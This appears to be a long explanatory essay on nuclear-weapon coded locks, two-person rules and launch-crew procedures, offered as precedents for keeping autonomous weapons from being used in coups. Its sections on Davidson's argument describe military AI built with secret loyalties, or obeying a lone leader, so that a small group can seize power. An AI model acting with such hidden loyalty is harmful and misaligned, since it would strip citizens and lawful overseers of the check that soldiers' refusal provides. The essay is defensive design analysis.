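# Nuclear weapon locks and two-person rules as models for coup-resistant autonomous weapons

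## Why coups need soldiers, and what autonomous weapons change

States that own nuclear weapons have long tried to keep any one person or small group from using them without a lawful order. They rely mainly on three safeguards. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Under a two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step without a second qualified person. Divided custody spreads the weapons, their parts or their codes among different people or organisations. Some AI researchers now propose similar safeguards for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. They worry mainly that someone could use such weapons in a coup.

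A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from within the state. In a military coup, officers remove the government. In a self-coup, also called an executive coup or *autogolpe*, a sitting leader uses the powers of office to remove the limits on them, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Political scientists who compile lists of coups often count only attempts to unseat the incumbent in which a member of the armed forces or security services takes an observable, unconstitutional step. Such lists exclude self-coups, many of which have no clear date anyway.

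### How a few hundred soldiers can take a state

Coups often involve small forces. In September 1960 Joseph Mobutu took Leopoldville, the capital of the Congo, with 200 men. In February 1966, 500 soldiers from a Ghanaian army of 10,000 brought down Kwame Nkrumah. In December 1967, 60 paratroopers removed General Christophe Soglo, the ruler of Dahomey (now Benin). Soglo had deposed a president four years earlier, when the country's whole army numbered about 800.

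Gabon in February 1964 shows how a small group can seize a government. About 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police took the presidential palace at night and dragged President Léon M'ba from his bed at gunpoint. One of the leading lieutenants had joined the plot only that day, and he told his company that it was going out on ordinary night manoeuvres. The plotters closed the airport, took the post office and the radio station, and broadcast statements every half hour. Nobody fired a shot during the takeover. The senior officers stayed at home, and the public did little, which the plotters took as approval. But they had not planned for France, which had a defence treaty with Gabon and sent paratroopers who put M'ba back in office within two days. Marshall's *Coups d’Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* does not class the episode with Ghana's coup of 1966 or the Gambia's of 1994, both of which put new rulers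 in power.

The same list suggests that a coup can succeed with little fighting. Marshall counts 27 deaths in Ghana in 1966, and none in Ghana in 1972 or the Gambia in 1994. But these were young states with small armies, so the figures are weak evidence about how many soldiers it would take to seize power in a large, old democracy.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Filan, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson gave one explanation of how a minority can win a coup. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup depends on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Almost no soldiers want to fight each other or end up on the losing side, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. They seize the radio station and a few important buildings, claim the backing of the senior generals, and rely on the silence that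 follows to make the claim believable. Sometimes they call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has already agreed, and nobody objects. Two thirds of an army may privately prefer the old government and still do nothing, because none of them can safely find out that the others feel the same way.

A toy model shows how much a commander's choice can depend on guessing what others will do. Let *p* be the commander's estimate of the probability that the coup will succeed, *L* the loss from ending up on the losing side, and *b* the value the commander places on having stood by the lawful government, whatever the outcome. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* from joining the plotters and *pL* − *b* from siding with the government, so the commander joins the coup when *p* is greater than 1/2 + *b*/(2*L*). If *b* is a fifth of *L*, that happens once the coup looks more than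 60 percent likely to succeed, even if the commander would much rather it failed. If *b* is at least as large as *L*, the commander sides with the government whatever the forecast. Real commanders can also do nothing, which usually suits the plotters.

Davidson thinks the United States is hard to overthrow by force for both reasons in this model. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, so *b* is high, and they expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so *p* is low.

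South Korea is the most instructive recent case because the attempt came from the top. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway, and 190 of them voted to demand an end to martial law. Yoon lifted it before morning. The troops had gone where their commanders sent them but did the job slowly and without much force, which was well short of a mutiny. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the speed of the vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive way in which soldiers and police carried out their orders. It's hard to say how the night would have gone if the soldiers had been eager.

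### The argument that automation removes the check

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that military AI could let a small group take or keep power by force without persuading an army. Their argument, in outline, has four steps. Anyone who seizes power needs many people to help or stand aside, and the chance that they will refuse limits what leaders and generals can attempt. States will hand more and more of soldiers' work to machines. Whoever controls those machines will be able to make them follow orders that soldiers would refuse. Nothing will replace the soldiers' refusal unless someone deliberately builds in a substitute. The conclusion depends on all four claims, and there are doubts about each.

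Soldiers' refusal seems to be a real limit in countries like the United States and South Korea, but this is much less clear elsewhere. The men sent on "night manoeuvres" in Libreville did not refuse, because nobody had told them what they were doing. Self-coups also tend to advance through courts, legislatures and appointments, with soldiers in the background. Davidson gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples, and says that mature democracies have lately looked far less robust against leaders who remove checks on themselves than against generals. Automated forces would matter most near the end of such a process, when protesters fill the streets and the leader needs a force to clear them.

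The claim about automation is the most speculative part. Davidson told Filan that he believes the world will end up with autonomous weapons, but he gave no date. He also said it was a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. He expects hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment and interact in complicated ways. Drones need people to move, arm and repair them, and those people can refuse too. A half-automated force may therefore keep much of the protection that soldiers' ability to refuse provides against coups.

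However, the argument doesn't depend on a fully automated army. Davidson suggests that a tenth of the force might be enough if it were loyal to the plotters and the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This resembles the Gabonese case, with software in the role the lieutenants played. A seemingly cautious design, in which machines stop and wait whenever the lawful chain of command is in doubt, could therefore help a plotter who controls the few machines that don't wait.

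Someone could gain control of the machines openly. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces, and the president says that military AI should of course follow the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. This may be legal. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but its drafters did not have robot armies in mind, and he isn't confident that its text would forbid one loyal to the president alone. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system, so that it serves a particular person or group. This is technically harder, because armed forces and their contractors inspect what they buy and auditors may find the loyalty later.

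Machines are also likely to be more obedient than soldiers because they have nothing like *L* in the toy model. They face no prison sentence and don't need to guess which side will win. Their behaviour in a crisis depends on the rules their makers and commanders have given them, so whom they will follow is settled before the crisis begins, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Plotters who don't control those rules can't bluff the machines with a radio broadcast, but those who do don't have to win anyone over.

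Davidson put the risk of an AI-assisted coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned from a couple of uncertain steps, each around 40 percent likely, which multiply to 16 percent. His estimate covers coups by AI companies as well as by presidents. The figure is mainly a sign that he takes the danger seriously. The argument that states should decide whom their machines obey before buying them in large numbers doesn't depend on it.

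### Orders that need more than one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a rule that no one should be able to direct automated forces alone. Orders could pass through several officials, or each order could need several approvals, possibly with judges able to veto it. Davidson described the same idea to Filan as a norm that military systems should report to many people. He also suggested installing AI from two companies in each robot, so that one system runs it and the other can shut it down.

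If several officials each command part of the force, a plotter has to win over many of them, and each will wonder what the others are doing, much as commanders do now. If every serious order needs several approvals, the plotter has to get enough people to agree. If officials have a veto instead, an order goes ahead unless someone objects.

The difference between a veto rule and an approval rule matters a great deal in a coup, because people usually respond to a coup by doing nothing. Under a veto rule, an order goes through if a frightened judge does nothing, but under an approval rule, a frightened official who does nothing blocks it. Plotters have always relied on this passivity, and the approval rule makes it work against them, which seems to me the strongest point in its favour.

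[Correction: the last sentence above should end "which is probably the strongest point in its favour."]

Filan raised a drawback of any such rule in the interview. Soldiers use judgment when they refuse orders, and some illegal acts have turned out well, including the rebellion that founded the United States. A rule in software would settle in advance which side an automated army takes if, say, a state tries to break away. Davidson accepted the point and had no firm answer. Judges are also an uncertain safeguard against a self-coup, since a leader who is removing checks usually starts with the courts.

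Nuclear weapons look like the obvious precedent because they raised the same problem earlier, by putting enormous force in the hands of a few people. Governments decided not to rely on those people's good character alone, so they designed equipment and procedures that required approval from more than one person. Some of those arrangements have since been through coups, most notably in Moscow in August 1991.

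The central design difficulty is the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when someone entitled to order its use does so, and must never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Suppose an order needs two officials, each reachable 95 percent of the time, and a plotter has a one in ten chance of winning over either one. If these chances are independent, requiring the second official cuts the chance of misuse from one in ten to one in a hundred, but raises the chance that a lawful order fails from 5 percent to about 10 percent. In a real crisis the chances would probably not be independent, because plotters may be holding both officials in the same building.

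### Possession, ability and authority

People often speak of "control" of a weapon as if it were one thing. A lock might govern any of three:

- Possession is physical hold of the weapon. Fences, guards and storage sites govern it.
- Technical ability to fire is having whatever the weapon needs in order to work, such as a code, a key or a trained crew.
- Authority to order is the legal right to decide that force may be used. Constitutions, statutes and chains of command govern it.

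Possession of a weapon, the ability to use it, and the authority to use it can each exist without the others. Rebels who overrun a storage site possess its bombs but may be unable to set them off if the bombs have working coded locks. A crew with an unlocked weapon has possession and ability but no authority. A president on a foreign trip may have authority but neither possession nor ability.

A coup is a fight over authority, but a lock can only test for a stand-in, usually a code or signature that the lawful authority is supposed to hold. This works well against a rebellious garrison that has the weapons but lacks the codes, and badly in a self-coup, where the leader who gives the unlawful order may hold valid codes. A soldier who receives such an order can at least ask whether it is legal. An autonomous weapon that checks only the code will accept the order unless its designers have also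 required the consent of someone the leader doesn't control.

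## The coded lock inside a nuclear weapon

The United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons partly because officials feared a coup in an allied country rather than at home. During the 1950s it had sent bombs and warheads to Western Europe to help NATO stop a Soviet invasion, and had assigned many of them to allied aircraft and missiles. By law only the president could authorize their use, and Americans had to keep possession of them. In practice, possession could mean very little. By one account, congressmen who inspected a German airfield in late 1960 found a German pilot in an aircraft that carried live nuclear weapons and was ready to take off. A single 18-year-old American sentry stood beside it with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was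 advising the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The congressmen's committee oversaw the American nuclear programme. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, its chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the United States had kept only "token custody" of its weapons in Europe. He recalled that Agnew had suggested an electronic device, with the master control in American hands, in case someone seized the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". Holifield worried most about France, where gunmen had recently fired into President de Gaulle's car, and he did not know who might succeed de Gaulle. The committee took credit for the idea of a lock, but according to Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* there is evidence that Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought of it first, in 1957 or 1958, but did not pursue it.

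### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 31 August 1961, as the crisis over Berlin deepened, President Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for urgent work on stronger control over NATO's nuclear weapons, according to notes on the documents that OpEdNews reprinted. That October, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, recommended coded controls and a two-person rule. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released their report.

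Kennedy gave the order on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually shortened to NSAM-160. He committed the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon that it had sent or would send to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. He attached a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which is more informative than the order itself. Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, from the easiest to the hardest:

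1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already gave some protection against a lone madman, and that the locks then available would probably solve the rest of that problem. He also expected the locks to deter troops who held the weapons. But he told Kennedy that no lock could fully achieve the fourth aim until designers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. At the time, Sandia's simple lock for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy would have caused a delay of only two to four hours for an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. The first locks could therefore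 stop a hasty or unskilled seizure but were a poor defence against rebels with time and expert help.

Wiesner priced five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiters and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood on alert, and engineers could have finished it by June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every weapon dispersed to NATO, including those in Britain and on American carriers in European waters. It was expected to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

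Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to take command of NATO's forces, accepted locks where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon, but he objected to putting a hurried device on weapons that only Americans could reach. He worried that if a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters, or communications failed, American troops might be left with weapons that didn't work, and the country would be "disarmed in effect". The worry was reasonable, since the congressional inspectors had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Even Holifield's committee, which had pressed for the locks, thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a computer-security researcher's talk based on unclassified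 sources, officers also resented the suggestion that anyone needed to protect the bombs from them.

Wiesner's answer to the worry about communications was that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked, and in an emergency a higher headquarters could release it to the American custodian standing next to the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to fire, and as easy to misuse, as it was without a lock. Even a good lock therefore gives little protection if commanders hand out the code early.

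According to Bellovin, the generals accepted the locks when they realised that they could then place weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Kennedy, too, tied the continued dispersal of weapons to NATO units to progress on locks for the Jupiters. Elliott (2005), in the MIT student paper *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, called it ironic that a control measure had encouraged the spread of the weapons. A government that trusts its locks may be willing to put more weapons in more dangerous places.

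### Fourteen years to fit them

The first test came within months, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

In March 1963 the government gave the programme top priority, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows. But that August, officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). By July 1964, a month before Wiesner's target date, the Pentagon had changed the plan, and the schedule attached to the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge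 Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) ran to 1966.

In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, and the US defence secretary learned that many of the tactical weapons in the region had no coded locks. Bellovin adds that the army and air force of one of the two countries apparently confronted each other over American weapons that year. A standoff between armed factions inside an allied state was close to what Holifield's committee had feared in 1960. After 1974 the Pentagon took another two years to finish fitting the locks in Europe, so the work ended about fourteen years after Kennedy's order.

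Many of the locks were also crude. In 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks. By Elliott's account, the locks on Minuteman missiles in the United States had no real effect until 1977 because Strategic Air Command had set all their codes to 00000000. The Navy long relied on procedures and, for some weapons, on a removable part that the local commander kept until it was time to fire. Ballistic-missile submarines got a coded control system only in the 1990s.

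### From combination locks to microprocessors

The simplest locks were mechanical, with three to five digits. Some had four so that two people could each hold half of the combination. On some bombs, the lock covered the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, Wiesner proposed keeping the plugs in safes that would destroy their contents if someone broke in. He had no hardware solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry.

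Engineers also developed electromechanical and later electronic locks, which they sorted into categories, or "CATs". The broad sequence is clear, though published accounts differ on some details.

| Type | Code | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 3 to 5 digits | Blocks a socket, a circuit or access to the arming controls |
| CAT A | One 4-digit code | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
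| CAT B | One 4-digit code | Made for bombs; the crew can enter the code from the cockpit, and technicians can relock the weapon or change the code |
| CAT C | 6 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong tries; possibly just a late CAT B |
| CAT D | Six different 6-digit codes | Different codes for different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
| CAT F | 12 digits | At least partly electronic, with a microprocessor |

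The limit on wrong tries probably matters more than the length of the code. If a lock has *n* digits and *c* valid codes, the chance of opening it in *k* guesses is about *ck*/10ⁿ. The early locks allowed unlimited guesses, so someone who had stolen a weapon could in principle try every combination. A CAT D lock has six valid codes among a million possibilities. If it allowed ten guesses (the real number isn't public), the thief's chance would be 6 × 10/1,000,000, or about 1 in 17,000. With twelve digits and one valid code, the chance would be 1 in 100 billion. With a limit on guesses, a code short enough to send over a poor radio link can protect a bomb. This is also one reason Bellovin doubts that these locks use public-key cryptography, which needs much longer keys.

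Having several codes let commanders unlock some weapons and leave others locked, so a single transmission could unlock one group of bombs at many bases. A training code lets a crew practise the whole procedure, with the weapon responding normally except that it doesn't arm. Elliott dates the big improvement in the locks to the 1980s, although engineers designed CAT D for the Lance, a missile the Army fielded in the 1970s. He found CAT D or CAT F locks on every bomb and cruise missile in the American stockpile of about 2005, but could not establish what type of lock, if any, the ballistic-missile warheads had.

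### Why the lock sits deep inside the weapon

A thief can defeat a lock by finding the combination or by bypassing the lock. Limits on guessing deal with the first danger. Designers saw early on that bypassing was the worse danger, because they had attached the first locks to the weapon's outer wiring.

In a 1961 memo, Agnew described a prototype lock with a small receiver deep inside the bomb, connected by a cable to a socket on the outside where the crew entered the code. Until the right signal came in, a switch in the receiver left a gap in the arming circuit, so the bomb couldn't charge the capacitors that fire its detonators. Anyone who wanted to bypass the lock would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together. Bellovin also found that some early locks carried false markings to mislead people without the manual. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, thought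 the manuals were so thorough that a disloyal soldier could learn from them how the weapons worked. He recommended cutting the detail and giving fewer people copies.

From 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory tried to make the weapon useless to anyone who interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. Engineers built the idea into the CAT D and CAT F locks. A weapon with one of these locks has a protective skin that detects intrusion. If someone breaches the skin or enters too many wrong codes, the weapon disables itself, and only the factory can repair it. Elliott reports that some of these locks can also disable a warhead violently, perhaps by remote command. The method is secret, and the explanations in circulation are speculation.

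This approach suits nuclear warheads because they are easy to spoil. An implosion weapon works only if high explosives squeeze its core almost perfectly evenly, which requires the detonators to be timed to well under a millionth of a second. If the explosives go off any other way, they can kill people nearby and scatter plutonium, but there should be no nuclear explosion. American designers aim for less than a one in a million chance that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosives will release nuclear energy equal to more than four pounds of TNT. The tamper response therefore only has to ruin one essential part. The thief would still have the plutonium, and a state with its own weapons laboratories could eventually make a weapon from it, but a group that wants a working bomb during a coup doesn't have that long.

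Most machines are much less fragile than a warhead. Someone who tears the ignition lock out of a car can still get the car to run, and people who capture a drone may be able to replace the computer that rejects their orders. Bellovin summed up the computer security lesson as "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it". A warhead has such a path, because it can't be set off unless the energy that fires its detonators reaches them in the right way. Bellovin also inferred that the lock should not contain the secret, so that someone who takes it apart doesn't learn how to arm the weapon. Both principles could apply to other weapons, but only if their designers can find a part that nobody can replace or do without.

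### What is documented and what is inferred

NSAM-160, the committee transcript, the memo on the early prototype, and an official summary of several lock categories are declassified. They establish why the government wanted locks, when it ordered them, and how the early ones blocked the arming circuit. Several specialists with access to officials have described the limits on guessing the code and the response to tampering. But how the newest locks work inside the weapon is still secret.

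The most popular theory, for which Bellovin found no published evidence, is that the code decrypts something the weapon needs in order to fire. Engineers could store the firing times in scrambled form and use the arming code as the key. A thief could not then bypass the lock by cutting out a switch, because the weapon would not hold the firing times in usable form. This would be the strongest kind of lock, but Bellovin doubted it would work well for a core surrounded by evenly spaced detonators. These all fire at the same moment, so there is little timing information to hide.

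Multiple codes are a further difficulty, since six different codes can't all be the same key. Each code could instead decrypt its own stored copy of one inner key, much as several passwords can open the same encrypted disk, but nobody has shown that the weapons do this. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official in charge of nuclear matters, wrote in 1987 that later locks used cryptological techniques, which makes it likely that they encrypt something but doesn't establish what.

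Bellovin suggested two possible designs. In one, the lock holds open several switches on the high-voltage path to the detonators. Early versions might have used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and later ones a microprocessor. In the other, the weapon's program or firing sequence is encrypted. He thought the design principle was clearer than the mechanism, and he ended his talk by saying "I still don't know anything definite". Elliott's paper covers much of the same ground, but it cites Bellovin for several of these points, so it isn't independent confirmation.

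The strength of the locks is also in doubt. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer's remark that bypassing one should be as hard as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end", and he concluded that bypassing a CAT F lock did not appear possible. Admiral Gerald Miller was more cautious when he testified to Congress in 1976, describing the locks as devices to reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation. Newer locks are surely better than those he knew. But the insiders who say that nobody can defeat them can't publish their tests, and the outsiders who say so haven't seen any.

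### Accident safety and launch codes

People often confuse coded locks with safety and security measures. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, treated safety, security and use control (together, "S2C") as separate disciplines. Safety devices prevent accidental detonation, while use control, which includes the PAL, prevents deliberate detonation without permission.

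In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. According to the National Security Archive, a single switch, still in its "safe" position, prevented an explosion. This was a safety failure, since nobody was trying to use the bomb.

Modern American designs surround the parts that detonate the weapon with a barrier that electrical energy can cross only if two "strong links" are both open. One opens after a deliberate input from an operator, and the other after the motions of a real flight. If each has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. Designers also include "weak links", which are parts the weapon needs in order to detonate, and choose them to break early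 so that a fire disables the weapon before it can open the barrier.

The operator's input is usually a pattern of 24 pulses. A random signal would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching it, and the device locks up after a single wrong pulse. Bellovin points out that the correct pattern isn't classified. Secrecy isn't needed to keep a fire or crash from arming the weapon, but without it the device would be useless against a thief. Some devices help a little with both accidents and theft. A warhead that arms only after it has sensed a missile's acceleration and free fall is safer in an accident, and it also forces a thief to steal the missile. Officers who worked with such devices could be touchy about them, as they were about locks. When Sandia staff called the flight sensors "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no goof-off personnel.

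The other protection that people mistake for a PAL is the set of codes a missile crew needs to launch. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes the PAL as protection for warheads in storage and transit. For missiles in silos and submarines, technicians unlock the PAL before they mount the warhead. After that, the crew depends on other codes. They check that a launch order is genuine by comparing its code with codes in their safe, and they need an unlock code, also supplied in the order, to fire the missiles it names.

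On some bombers, the crew can unlock the bombs from the cockpit during flight. On the B-1, Elliott reports, the bombs are unlocked before takeoff, and a separate coded switch stops the crew from releasing them until another code arrives.

Silo and submarine missiles carry more than 80 percent of deployed American strategic warheads, by Blair and colleagues' count, so the lock inside most of those warheads is already open. Protection against an unauthorized launch then depends on codes the crew doesn't have and on how many people must act together to fire.

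## Two-person rules and launch crews

American two-person rules cover technicians who service a warhead, teams that install launch codes, and guards at a silo whose alarms have failed, as well as the crews who fire the weapons. The aim stated in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The 2013 wording was stronger. According to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, the aim then was to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" do such a thing. The newer wording is probably more accurate, since people can distract or fool a colleague standing next to them.

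Both members of a two-person team must hold a reliability certificate, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to promptly detect a wrong or unauthorized step. A missile technician can't team with a cook, even a trustworthy one, because the cook may not know enough to recognize a wrong step. Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team either. If an unqualified specialist has to enter, two qualified people must go along, and both must know enough to spot a wrong step.

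The Air Force calls a place where nobody may be alone a no-lone zone. If someone is alone there and could tamper with a weapon, that is a violation even if nothing happens, and everyone who notices must report it. Stepping into a lavatory inside the zone is not a violation if the person can't reach anything important from there.

The Air Force also tries to separate people who can reach a weapon from people who know how to defeat its protections. Staff with a special clearance for information about weapons' vulnerabilities are not allowed to join a team that could get access to a weapon. Someone who corrupts a maintenance team therefore gains access to a weapon, but not necessarily the knowledge needed to misuse it.

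### From the message to the launch

A squadron of Minuteman missiles has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two officers. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a former centre in South Dakota. With some details from current rules, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speakers.
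2. The officers open a safe that holds sealed authenticators, which are codes for checking that an order is genuine. By Elliott's account, the safe opens only with keys from both officers. Each officer must authenticate the order.
3. The crew enables the missiles with the unlock code that came with the order. A code controller quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the public affairs office of a missile base, compared this to cocking a pistol.
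4. Each officer puts a launch key into a separate console. The commander reads out the codes and the deputy repeats them.
5. The officers turn their keys together. The switches at Delta One were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. In the current arrangement, a key and three other switches must turn at the same moment, which seems to take all four of the crew's hands.
6. The missiles register one "vote" to launch. A second vote must come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

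Blair and colleagues estimate that a crew needs two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire. One officer may sleep during a shift, but the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the authenticator container is unlocked.

A single vote can apparently also launch missiles, but only after a delay. It starts a timer, which must run for at least 30 minutes so that other centres can notice the command and cancel it. In 2005, Elliott put the delay at several hours. Designers presumably allowed this so that one surviving centre could carry out a genuine order after an attack. A second crew's approval is therefore needed only to launch without the delay, and a crew acting alone can succeed if no other crew vetoes the launch. In peacetime the veto is fairly strong, because at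 least two centres must be watching every missile and crews must immediately cancel any launch command they know to be unauthorized. The lone crew would also need the unlock code.

If only one centre can still watch and cancel, the crew must normally remove the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code for stopping a launch. As war approaches and readiness rises, commanders can send launch codes back to a lone centre, provided that two full crews serve there and both authenticate any order. This still requires four people, but because they are in one room instead of separate centres, an intruder or a domineering senior officer could put pressure on all of them at once.

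On a missile submarine, more people take part, but they all serve under one captain, and no other submarine has to vote for the launch. Radio signals that reach a submerged boat carry very little information, so the order is short. Officers check it against codes in a safe that needs two keys, and two senior officers then fetch the firing key from another safe. Meanwhile, much of the crew has to bring the boat to the right depth, speed and angle. The process takes 15 to 20 minutes. Elliott thought a crew could in theory conspire to launch because it didn't strictly need a code from outside. Blair and colleagues, writing fifteen years later, describe submarine crews receiving unlock codes with the order. Their account fits better with the coded controls the Navy added in the 1990s.

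### Screening the people

Two people offer little protection if both are unstable or disloyal. The Pentagon therefore screens anyone who works with nuclear weapons, their command systems or their code materials through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* lists the entry requirements, which include US citizenship, a security clearance, a new investigation every five years, and an official's confirmation that the person is reliable. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), military members must also take a drug test every calendar year and are evaluated for as long as they hold the job.

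The people around certified staff do most of the programme's daily work. According to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*, commanders normally certify their own staff, and doctors and supervisors also watch for problems. Members must report changes in their own lives, at work or at home, that could affect how they or their peers perform. The programme therefore relies partly on mutual observation, like the two-person rule, and depends on people being willing to report their colleagues.

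### How the procedures decayed

In *Beyond Crises*, the Harvard nuclear security scholar Bunn describes the American record as long periods of complacency, occasionally broken by an incident that forces improvements. He counts a 2007 flight among the signs that complacency had returned.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles bound for Barksdale, a base in Louisiana. None should have carried a nuclear warhead, but six did. Handlers skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake, and the officer who inspected the load looked only at the missiles under the other wing. The bomber stood overnight at Minot, flew south the next day, and stood for hours at Barksdale before ground staff noticed the warheads. Nobody had known they were there, so for about 36 hours they lacked the protection that the rules required. Many people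 had handled the missiles, but each group seems to have relied on an earlier one to have checked.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had cheated on a monthly proficiency exam. Investigators discovered the cheating during a drug inquiry. Some officers had texted the answers to others, and some who knew about it had kept quiet. The count grew from 34 officers to more than 90, nearly half the base's launch force. Officers needed 90 percent to pass, but many believed that anything short of a perfect score would hurt their careers.

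The cheating undermined both the knowledge and the peer reporting that the rule depends on. The exams tested whether officers knew enough to notice each other's mistakes, and every officer involved had passed a screening programme that relies on peers to report misconduct. Most launch officers did well when the Air Force retested them, which suggests that the bigger problem was silence about the cheating. A small group under shared pressure had learned to protect its members, and coup plotters would need to do much the same. The Pentagon reviewed its whole nuclear enterprise that year, and the GAO, which audits for Congress, was still tracking the reviews' 247 sub-recommendations in its 2017 report *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*.

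*Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a 2013 Associated Press report that crews at Minot and Malmstrom had each left the blast door of a launch centre open while one officer slept. Both officers must be awake when the door is open, because a sleeping officer can't help if someone walks in. The crews broke this rule deliberately. Nothing happened on either occasion, and a precaution against intruders can easily start to feel pointless when none ever come.

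### The third officer on B-59

The best-known story of one extra person preventing the use of a nuclear weapon comes from the Soviet submarine B-59, and its details are disputed. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges to make B-59 surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. The crew was exhausted, the boat was very hot, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, later recalled that Savitsky thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo.

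In the popular version, Savitsky needed the consent of both the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, Vasily Arkhipov. Maslennikov agreed and Arkhipov refused. The captain and political officer would have been enough on the other submarines in the group, so Arkhipov's consent was needed only because he happened to be aboard.

Orlov's account doesn't really contain this vote. He said that Savitsky got his temper under control, consulted both officers and decided to surface. He also gave the account decades later, and Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted it. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. He feared that a captain might take this for an attack, dive and fire back. Firing the torpedo seems to have required an order from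 Moscow, but some officers remembered looser spoken instructions before they sailed.

Arkhipov plausibly helped calm Savitsky, the frightened captain. This is decent evidence for having a second senior officer on the spot, but weak evidence for a formal rule of three. Savitsky also had no launch order, so Arkhipov could argue for restraint without disobeying anyone.

### A valid order from the wrong person

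When a Minuteman crew receives a correctly coded order, both officers check it against the same kind of code. The second officer protects against a misreading or a lie by the first, but not against a usurper who controls the codes, because both officers will then correctly conclude that the order is authentic.

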